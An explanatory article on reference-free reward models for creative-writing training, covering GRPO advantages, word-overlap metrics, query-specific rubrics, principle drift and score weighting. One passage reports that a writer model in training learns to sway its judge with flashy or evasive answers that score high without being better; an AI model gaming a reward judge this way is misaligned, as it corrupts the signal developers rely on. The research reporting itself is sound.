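# Reference-free reward models for creative writing

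## What a reward model is and what "reference-free" means

A reward model is a model that scores text. Developers use its scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. The language model writes something, the reward model scores it, and training adjusts the language model to make writing like the text that scored well more likely. For a sum or a computer program, the score can come from checking the answer, but a short story or a poem has no answer to check. Researchers who train models on creative writing therefore often use a reference-free reward model, which scores a text without comparing it to a reference text (an example that someone has picked out as correct or exemplary).

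The term "reference-free" is narrower than it sounds, because a reference-free score can still depend on thousands of human choices between stories, or on criteria that a model wrote with an exemplary answer in its input.

### Training by reward

Reward-based training starts with a language model that can already write, here called the writer model (papers say "policy"). Given a query (most papers say "prompt") such as "write a ghost story for children", the model produces a text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token at random from the probable continuations. The same query therefore yields a different story each time. During training, the writer model produces several texts for one query, a scorer gives each text a number, and the training procedure changes the model's weights to make the high-scoring texts more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable.

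How far each text moves the weights depends on its advantage. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the work on creative writing discussed below, the advantage of text *i* in a group of *G* texts with scores *r*₁ to *r*_G is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, the text's score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the writer model produces four ghost stories and a scorer rates them from 1 to 10. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 3.

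| Story | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +3 | +1.00 |
| B | 7 | +1 | +0.33 |
| C | 7 | +1 | +0.33 |
| D | 1 | −5 | −1.67 |

Training makes story A more likely, B and C slightly more likely, and D much less likely. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the divisor so that it cannot be zero. They also differ in how they compute the standard deviation, which *OR Else* (2026) notes affects the estimate. Dividing the sum of the squared deviations by three instead of four would give story A an advantage of 0.87.

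Only score differences within the group affect the advantages. Adding a point to all four stories' scores leaves the advantages unchanged, and so does compressing the scores. Scores of 7.3, 7.1, 7.1 and 6.5 give exactly the same advantages as 9, 7, 7 and 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in spread. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this effect for questions with right answers, where a group of nearly all correct or nearly all wrong answers has a small standard deviation and hence large advantages. For stories, it means that random variation in the scores of four equally good texts can change the writer model as much as a real difference in quality would.

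If all four scores are identical, every advantage is zero and the writer model learns nothing from that query. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026), a recipe for training small models to write long stories, describes this as a practical obstacle because scores within a group can become more alike as training continues. GRPO in its usual form also gives every token of a text the same advantage, so a good last line gets the same credit as the dull middle before it.

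### Why a story cannot be checked like a sum

The formula works with any score, and a good score is easy to get for mathematics. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how this is done for a large Chinese language model. For certain maths problems, the model must put its final answer in a box, and a fixed rule checks it. For programming problems, a compiler runs the code on test cases. The developers use such rules wherever they can because rules are hard to exploit.

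A ghost story has no equivalent of the box. Writing tasks, according to *StoryAlign* (2026), lack standardised solutions. An exemplary story would not help a scorer in the same way that a known answer helps a maths marker, because every correct solution has to arrive at that answer, while two excellent ghost stories need not have a single event in common. For reasoning problems, the known answer helps a lot. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had language models judge whether solutions were correct, with and without the right answer in the input. Half of the solutions were correct, so guessing would score 50%. Without the answer, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and eleven of the twelve models tested lost between 5.6 and 19 points. The twelfth, the smallest, did worse than guessing either way. The test did not include open-ended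 queries.

Measures that compare wording can penalize a good story for differing from the reference. The best known, BLEU, was introduced in 2002 for machine translation. It computes what share of the one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in an output also occur in a reference translation, averages the four shares, and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. This works reasonably well for translation because two good translations of a sentence tend to share a lot of wording. But if the reference is a ghost story set in a lighthouse and the writer model produces a better one set on a school bus, the two share little beyond stock phrases. The better story scores near zero, while a clumsy paraphrase of the lighthouse story scores well. Later measures are less strict but still compare the output with the reference. ROUGE counts how much of the reference appears in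 the output, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words' meanings in context.

The evidence on using such measures as training rewards is more mixed than their reputation suggests. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a 66-word appeal to save a television series. People rated one response 1 and another 4, but ROUGE gave them 0.06 and 0.08, and BERTScore scored the worse response slightly higher. Training on these measures also made a small model's answers worse, as judged by GPT-4, which rated them 3.59 out of 5 before training, 3.37 after training on ROUGE and 3.49 after training on BERTScore.

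By contrast, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU, given five reference answers written by language models, picked the response people preferred in 74.2% of pairs from general chatbot use. A large reward model did so in 77.6% of pairs, and always picking the longer response did so in 65.1%. On the creative tasks of a benchmark called WildBench, a writer model trained on BLEU scored 66.7, against 67.2 for one trained on a reward model. This is evidence against the view that training on word overlap must ruin creative writing. It is weaker support for BLEU as a measure of stories, because a language model did the scoring on WildBench, and Chang and colleagues attribute BLEU's agreement with people to factual accuracy and proper formatting, which add little to a story.

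### Judges, scalar reward models and generative reward models

A reference-free reward model scores a text using only the query and the text itself. The DeepSeek-V3 developers use this kind of model for creative writing. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists it alongside fixed rules and scoring against a reference answer, and describes its advantage as handling a broader range of queries.

A scalar reward model outputs one number per text. Developers usually build it from a language model and use the Bradley-Terry formula to fit it to human choices between pairs of texts. The formula converts the difference between two texts' scores into the probability that people prefer one to the other. The model is quick to run, but its scores don't show why one story got 0.7 and another 0.4.

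A judge is a language model trained or prompted to assess texts. A judge that supplies the training signal by writing out its verdict, often after listing criteria or reasoning about the text, is a generative reward model. For example, the one in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) analyzes a story's coherence, originality, emotional effect and other aspects, such as whether it followed its outline, before giving its verdict.

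Training with written verdicts may work better than training with scalar scores, although the difference is not large. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter writer model scored 33.3 on the creative-writing part of the ArenaHard benchmark before training. In separate runs, it reached 50.9 and 57.9 after training with two scalar reward models, and 61.9 with a generative one, which was an ordinary model given suitable instructions. The error margins of the best two results overlap slightly.

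### Four ways for human writing and human choices to enter

Yan and colleagues write a reference-free reward as *R*(*q*, *r*), a function of the query and the response, and a reference-based reward as *R*(*q*, *gt*, *r*), which also takes a ground-truth answer. The distinction therefore depends on what the scorer receives as input when scoring. The same judge can be reference-free or reference-based. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* contains two versions of a judge prompt, and the reference-based version just adds a reference answer.

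That fixes the word, but it leaves open much of what a reader might take "reference-free" to promise. Four questions need separate answers:

1. Does the scorer receive a reference text when it scores?
2. Did the person or model that wrote the criteria have a reference text to work from?
3. Did human preference labels train the scorer?
4. Did human-written examples train the writer model? (All language models learn from human writing in their initial training, so this concerns examples added afterwards.)

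A scorer is reference-free if it receives no reference text when it scores, regardless of the answers to the other questions. Papers use the term more loosely. *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the whole training method, and also uses it to mean that the writer model never trained on exemplary texts, although the reward model did learn from human choices between stories. The table compares *UniCreative* with *POLARIS*, the scorer of Li and colleagues, and a method from medicine and science in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

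| System | Reference text at scoring | Reference text when criteria are written | Preference labels or ratings train the scorer | Human-written examples train the writer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | No written criteria | Yes | No |
| Gunjal and colleagues | No | Yes | No, an off-the-shelf judge | No |
| Wei and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Rajendhran and colleagues | No | In part: three fixed criteria came from comparing model stories with human ones | No, an off-the-shelf judge | Yes |

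*Rubrics as Rewards* is hard to classify. For each question, a language model is given the question and a reference answer and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. The judge then receives the question, the response and the rubric, but not the reference answer, so the scoring is reference-free by the definition. In one published example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The reference answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents, and an "essential" criterion requires the response to recommend the same amount. A judge that applies this criterion is still comparing the response with the reference, though indirectly.

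Gunjal and colleagues measured how much the reference contributes by training the same model with different rewards and testing it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with scoring criteria by physicians. The model scored 35.9% when trained with rubrics written with reference answers, and 32.0% with rubrics written without them. It scored 31.7% when the reward came from a judge that compared each response directly with the reference answer, with no rubric, and 23.9% when the judge had neither. So most of the gain over the judge that had neither came from having criteria at all. When a stronger model, GPT-4o, wrote the rubrics without references, the score rose to 34.2%.

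These figures come from medicine, where a reference answer contains facts that any good response needs. In fiction, it would contain one author's choices. If the reference ghost story ends with the discovery that the narrator is dead, a criterion that requires this ending would penalize good stories that end differently, much as BLEU penalizes good answers that are worded differently. Some rubric-writing prompts guard against this. The one in *MatrixReward* (2026) gives the rubric writer four answers in order of quality, with instructions to treat the order as "guidance, not ground truth" and to write criteria that also suit other valid answers. A prompt in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) instead supplies a reference answer and leaves room in each criterion for a "gold standard answer", so part of the reference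 can become part of the scoring. The rubric-writing prompt shown in *Writer-R1* (2026) contains the query and no exemplary text, which is the cleanest arrangement for creative work.

A method can have criteria written for each query and still not be reference-free. *R2-Write* (2026) has such criteria for creative writing, but its reinforcement learning compares the writer model's outputs with reference texts.

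A reward model trained on human choices between stories, such as the 43,827 in the LitBench dataset, learns a good deal about human taste. It is still reference-free, because when it scores a new story it receives only the query and that story, not a preferred story from the dataset. It would also be reference-free if it compared the new story with another attempt by the same writer model, as the reward model in *UniCreative* does, because nobody has chosen that attempt as an example of good writing.

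A scorer can learn from ratings and still be reference-based. Li and colleagues trained their scorer, PrefBERT, on about 19,000 rated answers, and in their example it separated the two appeals that ROUGE and BERTScore had confused, giving them 0.45 and 0.82. But its input is always a reference answer joined to the text being scored, so training a writer model with it would require a reference for every query.

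*POLARIS* trains the writer model directly on human stories as well as its own. Each training group contains one published human story and five stories by the writer model, all paired with the same query. A model derived that query from the human story. The judge scores all six stories separately with one fixed rubric, so the scoring is reference-free. The mean and standard deviation come from the writer model's five stories only. The human story, which typically scores higher, gets its own advantage, at up to 0.4 of full strength. Because the writer model also learns from human fiction, any improvement in its stories may come partly from those examples and not only from the score. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore also trained a version without them for comparison.

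## Criteria written for each query

*POLARIS* has one fixed rubric, but in many other systems, including *UniCreative*, a language model writes new criteria for each query and a judge then assesses the texts against them. A criterion usually includes a description of each score level. For the children's ghost story, one criterion might be that the ghost is frightening at first but harmless by the end.

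A fixed list of criteria applies the same few qualities, such as coherence and originality, to every text. A genre checklist changes with the type of text but not with the query, so a limerick and an elegy would both be scored for imagery and rhythm. Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *WritingBench*, find both approaches in earlier tests of machine writing. LongBench-Write uses the same six dimensions for all responses. HelloBench uses different dimensions for each type of task, but the same ones for every query of that type. Wu and colleagues object that such lists leave out what a particular query requires in style, format or length. A judge with a fixed list also has no place to record whether a text properly used material supplied with the query, for instance whether a new chapter fits the chapters before it.

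### Five criteria for one poem

Suppose the query is "Write a twelve-line poem to my grandmother, who is losing her memory. Never use the word 'forget'." A rubric for it might contain these five criteria, each with a scale from 1 to 10 (the table omits some levels):

| Criterion | 1–2 | 5–6 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Fewer than nine lines or more than fifteen | Eleven or thirteen lines | Exactly twelve lines |
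| Forbidden word | "Forget" appears | Only a related form appears, such as "forgotten" | No form of the word appears |
| Address to the grandmother | "She" throughout | A mixture of "she" and "you" | "You" throughout |
| Memory loss in particulars | No mention of it, or a bare statement | One concrete instance among general statements | A reader could infer it from things she says, does or mislays |
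| Emotional depth | Little emotional effect | Some emotional effect | Profound and moving |

A program can check the first two criteria, but whoever writes the rubric must first decide whether "forgotten" breaks the rule, because the query doesn't say. The third and fourth need a reader, but the reader knows what to look for. Two people who disagree about whether the poem is good could still point to the same line about the house keys in the fridge.

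The fifth criterion, emotional depth, is just another name for "good". Someone who loves the poem will score it high and someone who dislikes it will score it low, so the criterion doesn't help them judge it. It also isn't specific to the query, since it would fit a wedding speech too. A model can write a criterion for one query and still produce an item from the fixed list.

Deleting it wouldn't solve the problem, because doggerel could get full marks on the other four. Replacing it with something checkable could exclude good poems. "The last line returns to an object from the first" is easy to verify, but most good poems for this grandmother would fail it. The fourth criterion already has a mild form of this fault, because a fine poem might state the loss plainly in its first line and then be about everything the speaker now has to remember for both of them. Making criteria easier to check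 often rules out good texts, and it is an open question whether any list can capture what makes a poem good.

Checkable criteria also need a scorer that checks them. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a slogan for extreme-sports equipment that must start with the letter X and have at most 15 words. One candidate meets both conditions, while the other starts with "eXperience" and has 16 words. A reward model for writing quality gives the first 8.9 and the second 9.0, so training on that score would favour the slogan that breaks both rules.

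Liao and colleagues' training runs show the same conflict on a larger scale. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on writing quality alone, its WritingBench score rose from 6.14 to 7.05 out of 10, but its score on ComplexBench, a test of multi-part instructions, fell from 74.8% to 68.4%. Training only on whether a response met every checkable constraint raised the ComplexBench score to 83.9% but lowered the WritingBench score to 5.73. Training on both signals, with a penalty large enough to give every response that broke a constraint a negative advantage, raised the scores to 7.93 on WritingBench and 79.0% on ComplexBench.

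Liao and colleagues treat the constraints as pass or fail because they think a creative text that meets only some of them is as useless as one that meets none. For the poem, this would mean that thirteen lines are as bad as thirty, and that the first two rows of the table should have no middle levels. That seems right for the forbidden word but rather harsh for the line count.

### How the criteria compare with human choices

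WritingBench is a large test of writing ability from researchers at Alibaba and two Chinese universities, and many later systems have adopted its scoring method. The method has two steps and uses no reference text. First, a language model reads the query and writes five criteria, each with a name, a description and five score levels, from 1–2 up to 9–10. Then a judge gives the response a whole-number score from 1 to 10 on each criterion and must justify each score by referring to specific passages. The overall score is the average of the five.

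Some criteria come out vague because of the instructions for the first step. These give relevance, coherence, depth and specificity as examples of what the criteria should capture, and the template describes the top level as "Outstanding in this aspect, with no noticeable issues". A model that follows the template closely could repeat the fixed list and add only details from the query, such as the grandmother's name.

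Using a large model for both steps is expensive, so Wu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter critic that does only the scoring. It learned from 50,000 examples, each containing a query, a response, a criterion, and the score and justification a larger model gave.

To find out whether the scores match human judgement, Wu and colleagues took 300 queries from all 100 of the benchmark's subdomains and randomly picked two responses to each, from different models. Five annotators with a background in linguistics chose the better response or declared a tie. Wu and colleagues compared these choices with the scores from criteria written for each query and from two fixed sets of criteria that domain experts had written.

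| Criteria | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge | 7B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed list for all queries | 69% | 65% | – |
| One fixed list per domain | 40% | 59% | – |
| Five criteria per query | 79% | 87% | 83% |

With 300 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 4 to 6 points. Query-specific criteria beat the fixed list by 10 points with one judge and 22 with the other, so their advantage is probably real. The critic's position between the two larger judges could easily be due to chance.

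The lists that experts wrote for each domain did worst. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how varied the queries within a domain are. The domain "Literature and Art" contains poems and novel manuscripts, but also greeting messages, book reviews, podcast scripts and game designs. Criteria that suit a novel will penalize a good birthday greeting, whereas a general list avoids this problem. The choice of judge also matters a great deal, since the same domain lists gave 40% with ChatGPT and 59% with Claude. Because annotators could declare a tie, 40% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.

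The annotators chose between whole responses with the query's requirements in mind, and did not fill in the model's rubric. This is a strength of the design because their choices could contradict the criteria, as they did in 13% to 21% of cases.

The test is much weaker evidence about creative writing. Literature and art account for 242 of the 1,239 queries, or about a fifth, and the rest are requests for things like contracts, lesson plans and patent applications. The agreement figures combine all six domains. If literature made up a fifth of the test pairs, 71% agreement on literature and 91% on everything else would still average to 87%. Lower agreement on literature would not be surprising, because business documents have more explicit requirements than poems do.

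For the later conference version, Wu and colleagues reduced the benchmark to 1,000 queries, 183 of them in literature and art. Claude 3.7 now writes the criteria, and the critic was trained on 155,000 instances that Claude 3.7 scored. The critic agrees with people 84% of the time, compared with 67% and 58% for the fixed lists. Two changes make it harder to assume that the critic would be as accurate when used to train a writer model. Its training instances use WritingBench's own queries and criteria, so they probably include the queries used to measure its agreement with people, though with different responses. Human annotators also reviewed the criteria, which nobody does for the thousands of rubrics in a training run.

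It is less clear whether the scores pick out better training texts. In the first version, Wu and colleagues scored 24,000 training examples, kept the higher-scoring half and trained two small models on it. Both models reached 8.49 on WritingBench, compared with 8.46 and 8.45 when trained on all 24,000 examples. Half the data was enough, but there is little sign that the higher-scoring half was better to learn from, even though the same critic selected the examples and scored the trained models.

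The critic is also unreliable on some requirements that a simple program could check reliably. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is less precise for complicated length requirements, such as a separate word count for each part of a text. They suggest adding rule-based checks, which would also make sense for checking that the grandmother poem has twelve lines.

### Better criteria and how to get them

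A judge can write criteria for any query, but many of these criteria don't help. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a small test in which GPT-4o wrote criteria, which the paper calls "principles", and then scored responses with them. Principles that a judge had written for itself barely improved its accuracy. The researchers then kept only the principles that had led to the correct verdict, and these helped more. In one comparison, accuracy on difficult chat questions was 77.8% with the selected principles and 75.9% with the unselected ones. This selection can't be used on new texts because it requires knowing the right answers, but the result indicates that better criteria can improve accuracy even if the judge stays the same.

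Using more criteria can also help. *Generative Reward Modeling via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had an 8-billion-parameter model compare pairs of responses on one criterion at a time, then combined the verdicts. Accuracy rose as the number of criteria increased from one to nine, with a gain of 11.6% on reasoning questions.

Nine judgements per pair take a lot of computation, so Liang and colleagues also trained a model to write the most useful criteria first. They ranked criteria by the difference between the two responses' scores, which favours criteria that separate the texts clearly. This is a sensible way to filter out "emotional depth" if every poem gets a 7 for it. But it could also put line count first when one poem is much longer than the other, even though readers rarely prefer a poem for its line count.

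*Writer-R1* puts the effort into how the rubric comes about. A 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, builds each one in three steps:

1. It proposes 15 to 20 candidate dimensions, each with a reason and an account of how to observe it. At least half have to be specific to the query.
2. It merges and selects until 5 to 8 dimensions remain. For the grandmother poem, "tenderness" and "warmth towards the grandmother" would become one dimension, so that the same quality doesn't count twice.
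3. In a separate call for each dimension, it writes 5 to 8 score levels. Neighbouring levels must differ in something that a reader can observe in the text.

The levels for the quality of an argument, for example, might depend on whether there is relevant evidence, whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and whether the text explains the connection. Each level covers two scores, so a dimension's maximum score is between 10 and 16. The reward is the sum of the scores divided by the sum of the maximum scores. A dimension with eight levels therefore has 1.6 times the weight of one with five, although the number of levels is unrelated to the dimension's importance.

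This process produced rubrics for 19,000 queries. For 15,000 of them, Qwen3-32B wrote five texts per query, and the writer model learned to imitate the one with the highest rubric score. The remaining 4,000 or so were used for reinforcement learning, with eight texts per query and Qwen3-32B as the judge. A smaller model, RubricGen-4B, learned from all 19,000 examples to write a complete rubric in one step, so new queries don't need the original three.

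To test the procedure, they trained the same 4-billion-parameter writer model with rubrics that Qwen3-32B had written in a single step. The scores come from WritingBench, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | All domains | Literature and art |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| Imitation, no rubric in the input | 0.725 | 0.66 |
| Imitation, one-step rubrics | 0.719 | 0.65 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, one-step rubrics | 0.766 | 0.78 |
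| Imitation, three-step rubrics | 0.816 | 0.77 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, three-step rubrics | 0.863 | 0.84 |

The final difference of 0.097 between three-step and one-step rubrics was already there after imitation, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then added 0.047 in both cases. The comparison therefore supports using three-step rubrics to choose examples and instruct the writer model, but it isn't strong evidence that they make a better reward. In literature and art, reinforcement learning added more with the one-step rubrics (0.13) than with the three-step ones (0.07), perhaps because there was more left to improve.

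The rubric instructs the writer model, which receives it before writing, both throughout training and on the benchmark, where RubricGen-4B supplies a rubric for each query. A language model also generates WritingBench's own criteria from the same query, so the two sets probably overlap a good deal. The writer model would then have most of the grading criteria before it writes.

Two other results fit this explanation. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a large model with no training on these rubrics, scored 0.796 on WritingBench when it answered directly and 0.864 when it could revise its drafts up to four times with feedback based on RubricGen-4B's criteria. On HelloBench, whose criteria are the same for every query within a task, the 4-billion-parameter Writer-R1 gained 0.059 over the untrained model, compared with 0.182 on WritingBench. HelloBench also includes summaries and question answering, so the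 comparison is only suggestive. The improvement is still real, since a user would also get the rubric's help, but the score is a poor measure of how much the writer model learned from the reward.

*Writer-R1* also reports a human evaluation, in which four experts scored anonymous responses. They gave the 4-billion-parameter model 0.708, up from 0.546 before training, and the 8-billion-parameter model 0.741, up from 0.592. But the experts used the same criteria, scale and averaging as the language-model judges, so their scores are a good check on whether the judges applied the criteria properly but a poor check on the criteria themselves. If a rubric for the grandmother poem doesn't mention how the lines sound, an expert who follows it will ignore the sound too. The annotators for WritingBench had no such rubric to follow, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

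The choice of judge particularly affects the results for literature. In literature and art, WritingBench's critic scores the 4-billion-parameter Writer-R1 above LongWriter-Zero, a specialized writing model eight times its size, by 0.84 to 0.79. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GLM-5.1 score LongWriter-Zero higher (0.682 to 0.651 and 0.529 to 0.480), and Kimi-K2 scores the two almost equally. All three still score Writer-R1 well above the untrained model, so the evidence that it improved is stronger than the evidence for its place in the ranking.

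### Fixing the criteria before reading the text

Writer-R1's rubrics are written before there is any text to score. Many generative reward models instead read the text first, then write criteria and a verdict in a single output. This lets the criteria shift to suit the text, a problem *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards* (ICML 2026) calls principle drift.

After reading a poem to the grandmother that uses many elaborate metaphors, the judge might write that a good poem on this subject needs rich imagery, and give the poem a 9. If the next poem is a plain list of things she has mislaid, the judge might write that the subject needs restraint, and give another 9. Each verdict is reasonable, but the two scores measure different things. Because the scores are equal, GRPO gives both poems the same advantage, even if one is better.

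The problem gets worse if the writer model can influence the judge's criteria. According to *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards*, a model in training quickly learns to do this with flashy or evasive answers that earn high scores without being any better.

The proposed remedy is to write the criteria from the query alone. The method is called IP-GRM, for Independent Principle Generative Reward Model. With *q* for the query, *c* for the criteria, *y* for the text, *j* for the written judgement and *r* for the score, it has two stages:

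$$c \sim P(c \mid q), \qquad (j, r) \sim P(j, r \mid q, c, y)$$

In the first stage, the model writes its criteria without access to the text. The project page, *IP-GRM for Creative Writing*, expresses the aim as *I*(*c*; *y* | *q*) = 0, meaning that the criteria *c* and the text *y* have zero mutual information given the query *q*. Someone who already knows the query would therefore learn nothing about the text from the criteria. Writing the criteria first also saves work, because IP-GRM can store one set and use it for a group of eight texts, while a judge that writes its criteria after reading would need eight sets.

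The project consists of a 16-billion-parameter reward model, 8,000 training examples of criteria and judgements, and an 8-billion-parameter creative-writing model trained with GRPO on the resulting scores. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards* reports more stable training, a judge that was much harder to fool, and noticeably better answers from the trained models in creative writing, safety and reasoning.

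Strictly, the equation does not hold for Writer-R1, although its rubrics also come first, because the writer model reads the rubric and adapts its text to the criteria. This doesn't reintroduce principle drift, since all eight texts in a group are still scored against the same rubric.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, measured how much it matters whether a judge writes its criteria before or after reading the response. They had one judge, Qwen3-Max, score responses in three ways: without written criteria, with criteria it wrote after reading both the query and the response, and with criteria it wrote from the query alone and used for every response. They used three benchmarks, which have different numbers of responses per query.

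| Criteria | RewardBench (2 responses) | RewardBench 2 (4 responses) | RM-Bench (6 responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None required | 90.0 | 76.7 | 79.8 |
| Written after reading each response | 90.3 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| Written from the query alone | 90.6 | 79.8 | 83.0 |

Writing the criteria first gave better results on all three benchmarks, by 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 points. Hu and colleagues point out that the advantage grows with the number of responses, as it should if the problem is inconsistency between them. The trend is weak evidence for this, because it rests on only three benchmarks, which also differ in content and difficulty. The improvements are also small, and the benchmarks test general chat, reasoning and safety, where there is often a correct answer. Principle drift could be a bigger problem for poems, because a judge can justify almost any quality in a poem after the fact, but these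 benchmarks don't test that.

Benchmark results can't settle how well a judge works in training. A benchmark's responses are fixed, while a writer model in training changes its responses to score higher with the judge. Writing the criteria first may therefore help more in training than its advantage of one or two points on a benchmark suggests.

Fixing the criteria early doesn't make them good, so Hu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write better ones. They started from about 5,700 queries, each with a preferred and a rejected response. For each query, the model writes four sets of criteria and scores both responses twice with each set. A set then earns the reward

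$$R_{\text{criteria}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left(s_j^{\text{preferred}} > s_k^{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

where *s* is a score and *n* is the number of times the model scored each response. This is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response came out ahead. With *n* = 2 there are four comparisons, and a set that gets three of them right earns 0.75. Variety in the criteria seems to be worth more than repeated scoring. Four sets with two scorings each led to an average of 77.4 on five benchmarks, while two sets with four scorings each led to 74.4, at nearly the same cost.

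In this method, preference labels are used to choose which criteria to keep, but the model still writes the criteria without seeing the response it will score. Nobody can list in advance everything that a good text might do, so the criteria can miss a response's strengths. If the lines of the grandmother poem grow shorter as her memory goes, and no criterion mentions form, the poem gets no credit for its best idea. Hu and colleagues allow for this by letting the judge adjust the final score for things the criteria don't cover. The adjustment helps the judge credit the surprises that people value in creative writing, but it also brings back some of the drift.

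Some recent reward models still write their criteria after reading the responses. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), the reward model reads two responses together, writes criteria for comparing them, and decides which response is better on each criterion or whether they tie. It judges both responses by the same criteria, so the two poems could not each get a 9 for opposite virtues. The criteria can also cover the shortening lines. But the model could still choose criteria that favour the response it already prefers. It also writes new criteria for every pair, so a poem that beats three others may have won each time for a different reason.

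## From criteria to a score: ratings, comparisons and learned scores

GRPO needs one number for each text. A rubric with five criteria produces five numbers, and a judge that compares two texts produces only a winner. Developers get a single number by averaging ratings, counting wins, or training a scalar reward model on human choices.

### Averages and their hidden weights

If a judge gives text *y* a score *s*_k on each of *K* criteria, and the weights *w*_k add up to 1, the reward is

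$$R(q, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s_k(q, y)$$

WritingBench weights its five criteria equally, so each *w*_k is 1/5. Suppose a judge scores two poems to the grandmother this way:

| Criterion | Poem A | Poem B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 | 6 |
| Forbidden word | 8 | 7 |
| Address to the grandmother | 8 | 8 |
| Memory loss in particulars | 7 | 10 |
| Emotional depth | 8 | 9 |
| Average | 8.0 | 8.0 |

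Poem B has thirteen lines but much better details. In a GRPO group of just these two poems, both advantages would be zero. If the rubric also contained "concrete images from her daily life", which mostly repeats the fourth criterion, the judge would give 7 and 10 again. The averages would become 7.83 and 8.33, and the advantages −1 and +1. If the extra criterion had repeated the first one instead, poem A would have won by 8.17 to 7.67. The choice of criteria and the overlap between them set the weights, even though nobody chose to make details or length count double.

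Hu and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model score the same responses several times on a scale from 0 to 10. The variance of the scores was 0.62 with fixed criteria and 1.42 when the model wrote new criteria each time, so more than half of the variation in the second case came from the changing criteria.

An average also lets high scores on easy criteria make up for failing an essential one, a weakness that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes. A poem that uses the word "forget" could get 1 on the second criterion and 10 on the other four, for an average of 8.2, higher than both A and B. *RLMR* prevents this by penalizing a broken constraint.

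The obvious remedy is to weight the criteria explicitly. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, had a language model compare the criteria two at a time and decide which mattered more for the query. They converted these judgments into weights, which raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points over equal weights on six benchmarks of response pairs. Asking the model to assign all the weights at once helped much less, changing accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points.

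*From Structure to Validity* (2026), however, found no consistent improvement when it kept the criteria and judgements fixed and changed only how they were combined. One of the schemes it tested, which gives less weight to criteria whose scores rise and fall together, had beaten equal weights on all six of Yang and colleagues' benchmarks. Reweighting seems to help modestly at best, and better criteria will probably help more.

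A criterion's stated weight does not by itself determine its influence on the score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain, Δ_k, as the average score a judge gives to texts that satisfy the criterion minus the average for texts that don't. The criterion's effective weight is its stated weight times its gain, *w*_k Δ_k. Suppose poems typically get 10 for length if they satisfy that criterion and 2 if they don't, but 8 and 7 for emotional depth. If both criteria have the same stated weight, length has eight times the influence.

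Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain can make rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues did this with a small judge, Mistral-7B, using the correct labels to calculate the gains, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This is partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. A judge may also be right to separate texts more sharply on the criteria it can assess well. Fan and colleagues instead limit how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two texts. When used as a GRPO reward, this method gave the best WritingBench score of those they compared.

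### Ratings that bunch and drift

Averaging assumes that a judge uses its scale consistently. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had twelve judges rate responses to 5,000 queries, ten times per response. The most consistent judges gave a response their most common rating 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent only 40% to 50%. The ratings also bunched near the top. Some of the stronger judges gave an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to the response that the dataset marked as worse in each pair. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave both responses the same rating in about 43% of pairs on a five-point scale and 27% on a ten-point scale.

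A finer scale doesn't solve the problem. When GPT-5 rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100 in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), it used only about 20 different values and tied 67% of pairs. Hu and colleagues chose half-point steps because steps of 0.1 often led to scores that the evidence didn't support.

Judges also differ in how harsh they are. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judges mark student essays. On Portuguese essays marked out of 1,000, the harshest and the most lenient judge were 219 points apart on average, although their scores correlated about equally well with human marks. Switching to another version of the same judge changed its scores by up to 133 points. A constant difference in harshness cancels out within a GRPO group, but it matters when a developer compares scores from different runs or keeps only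 texts that score above a fixed threshold.

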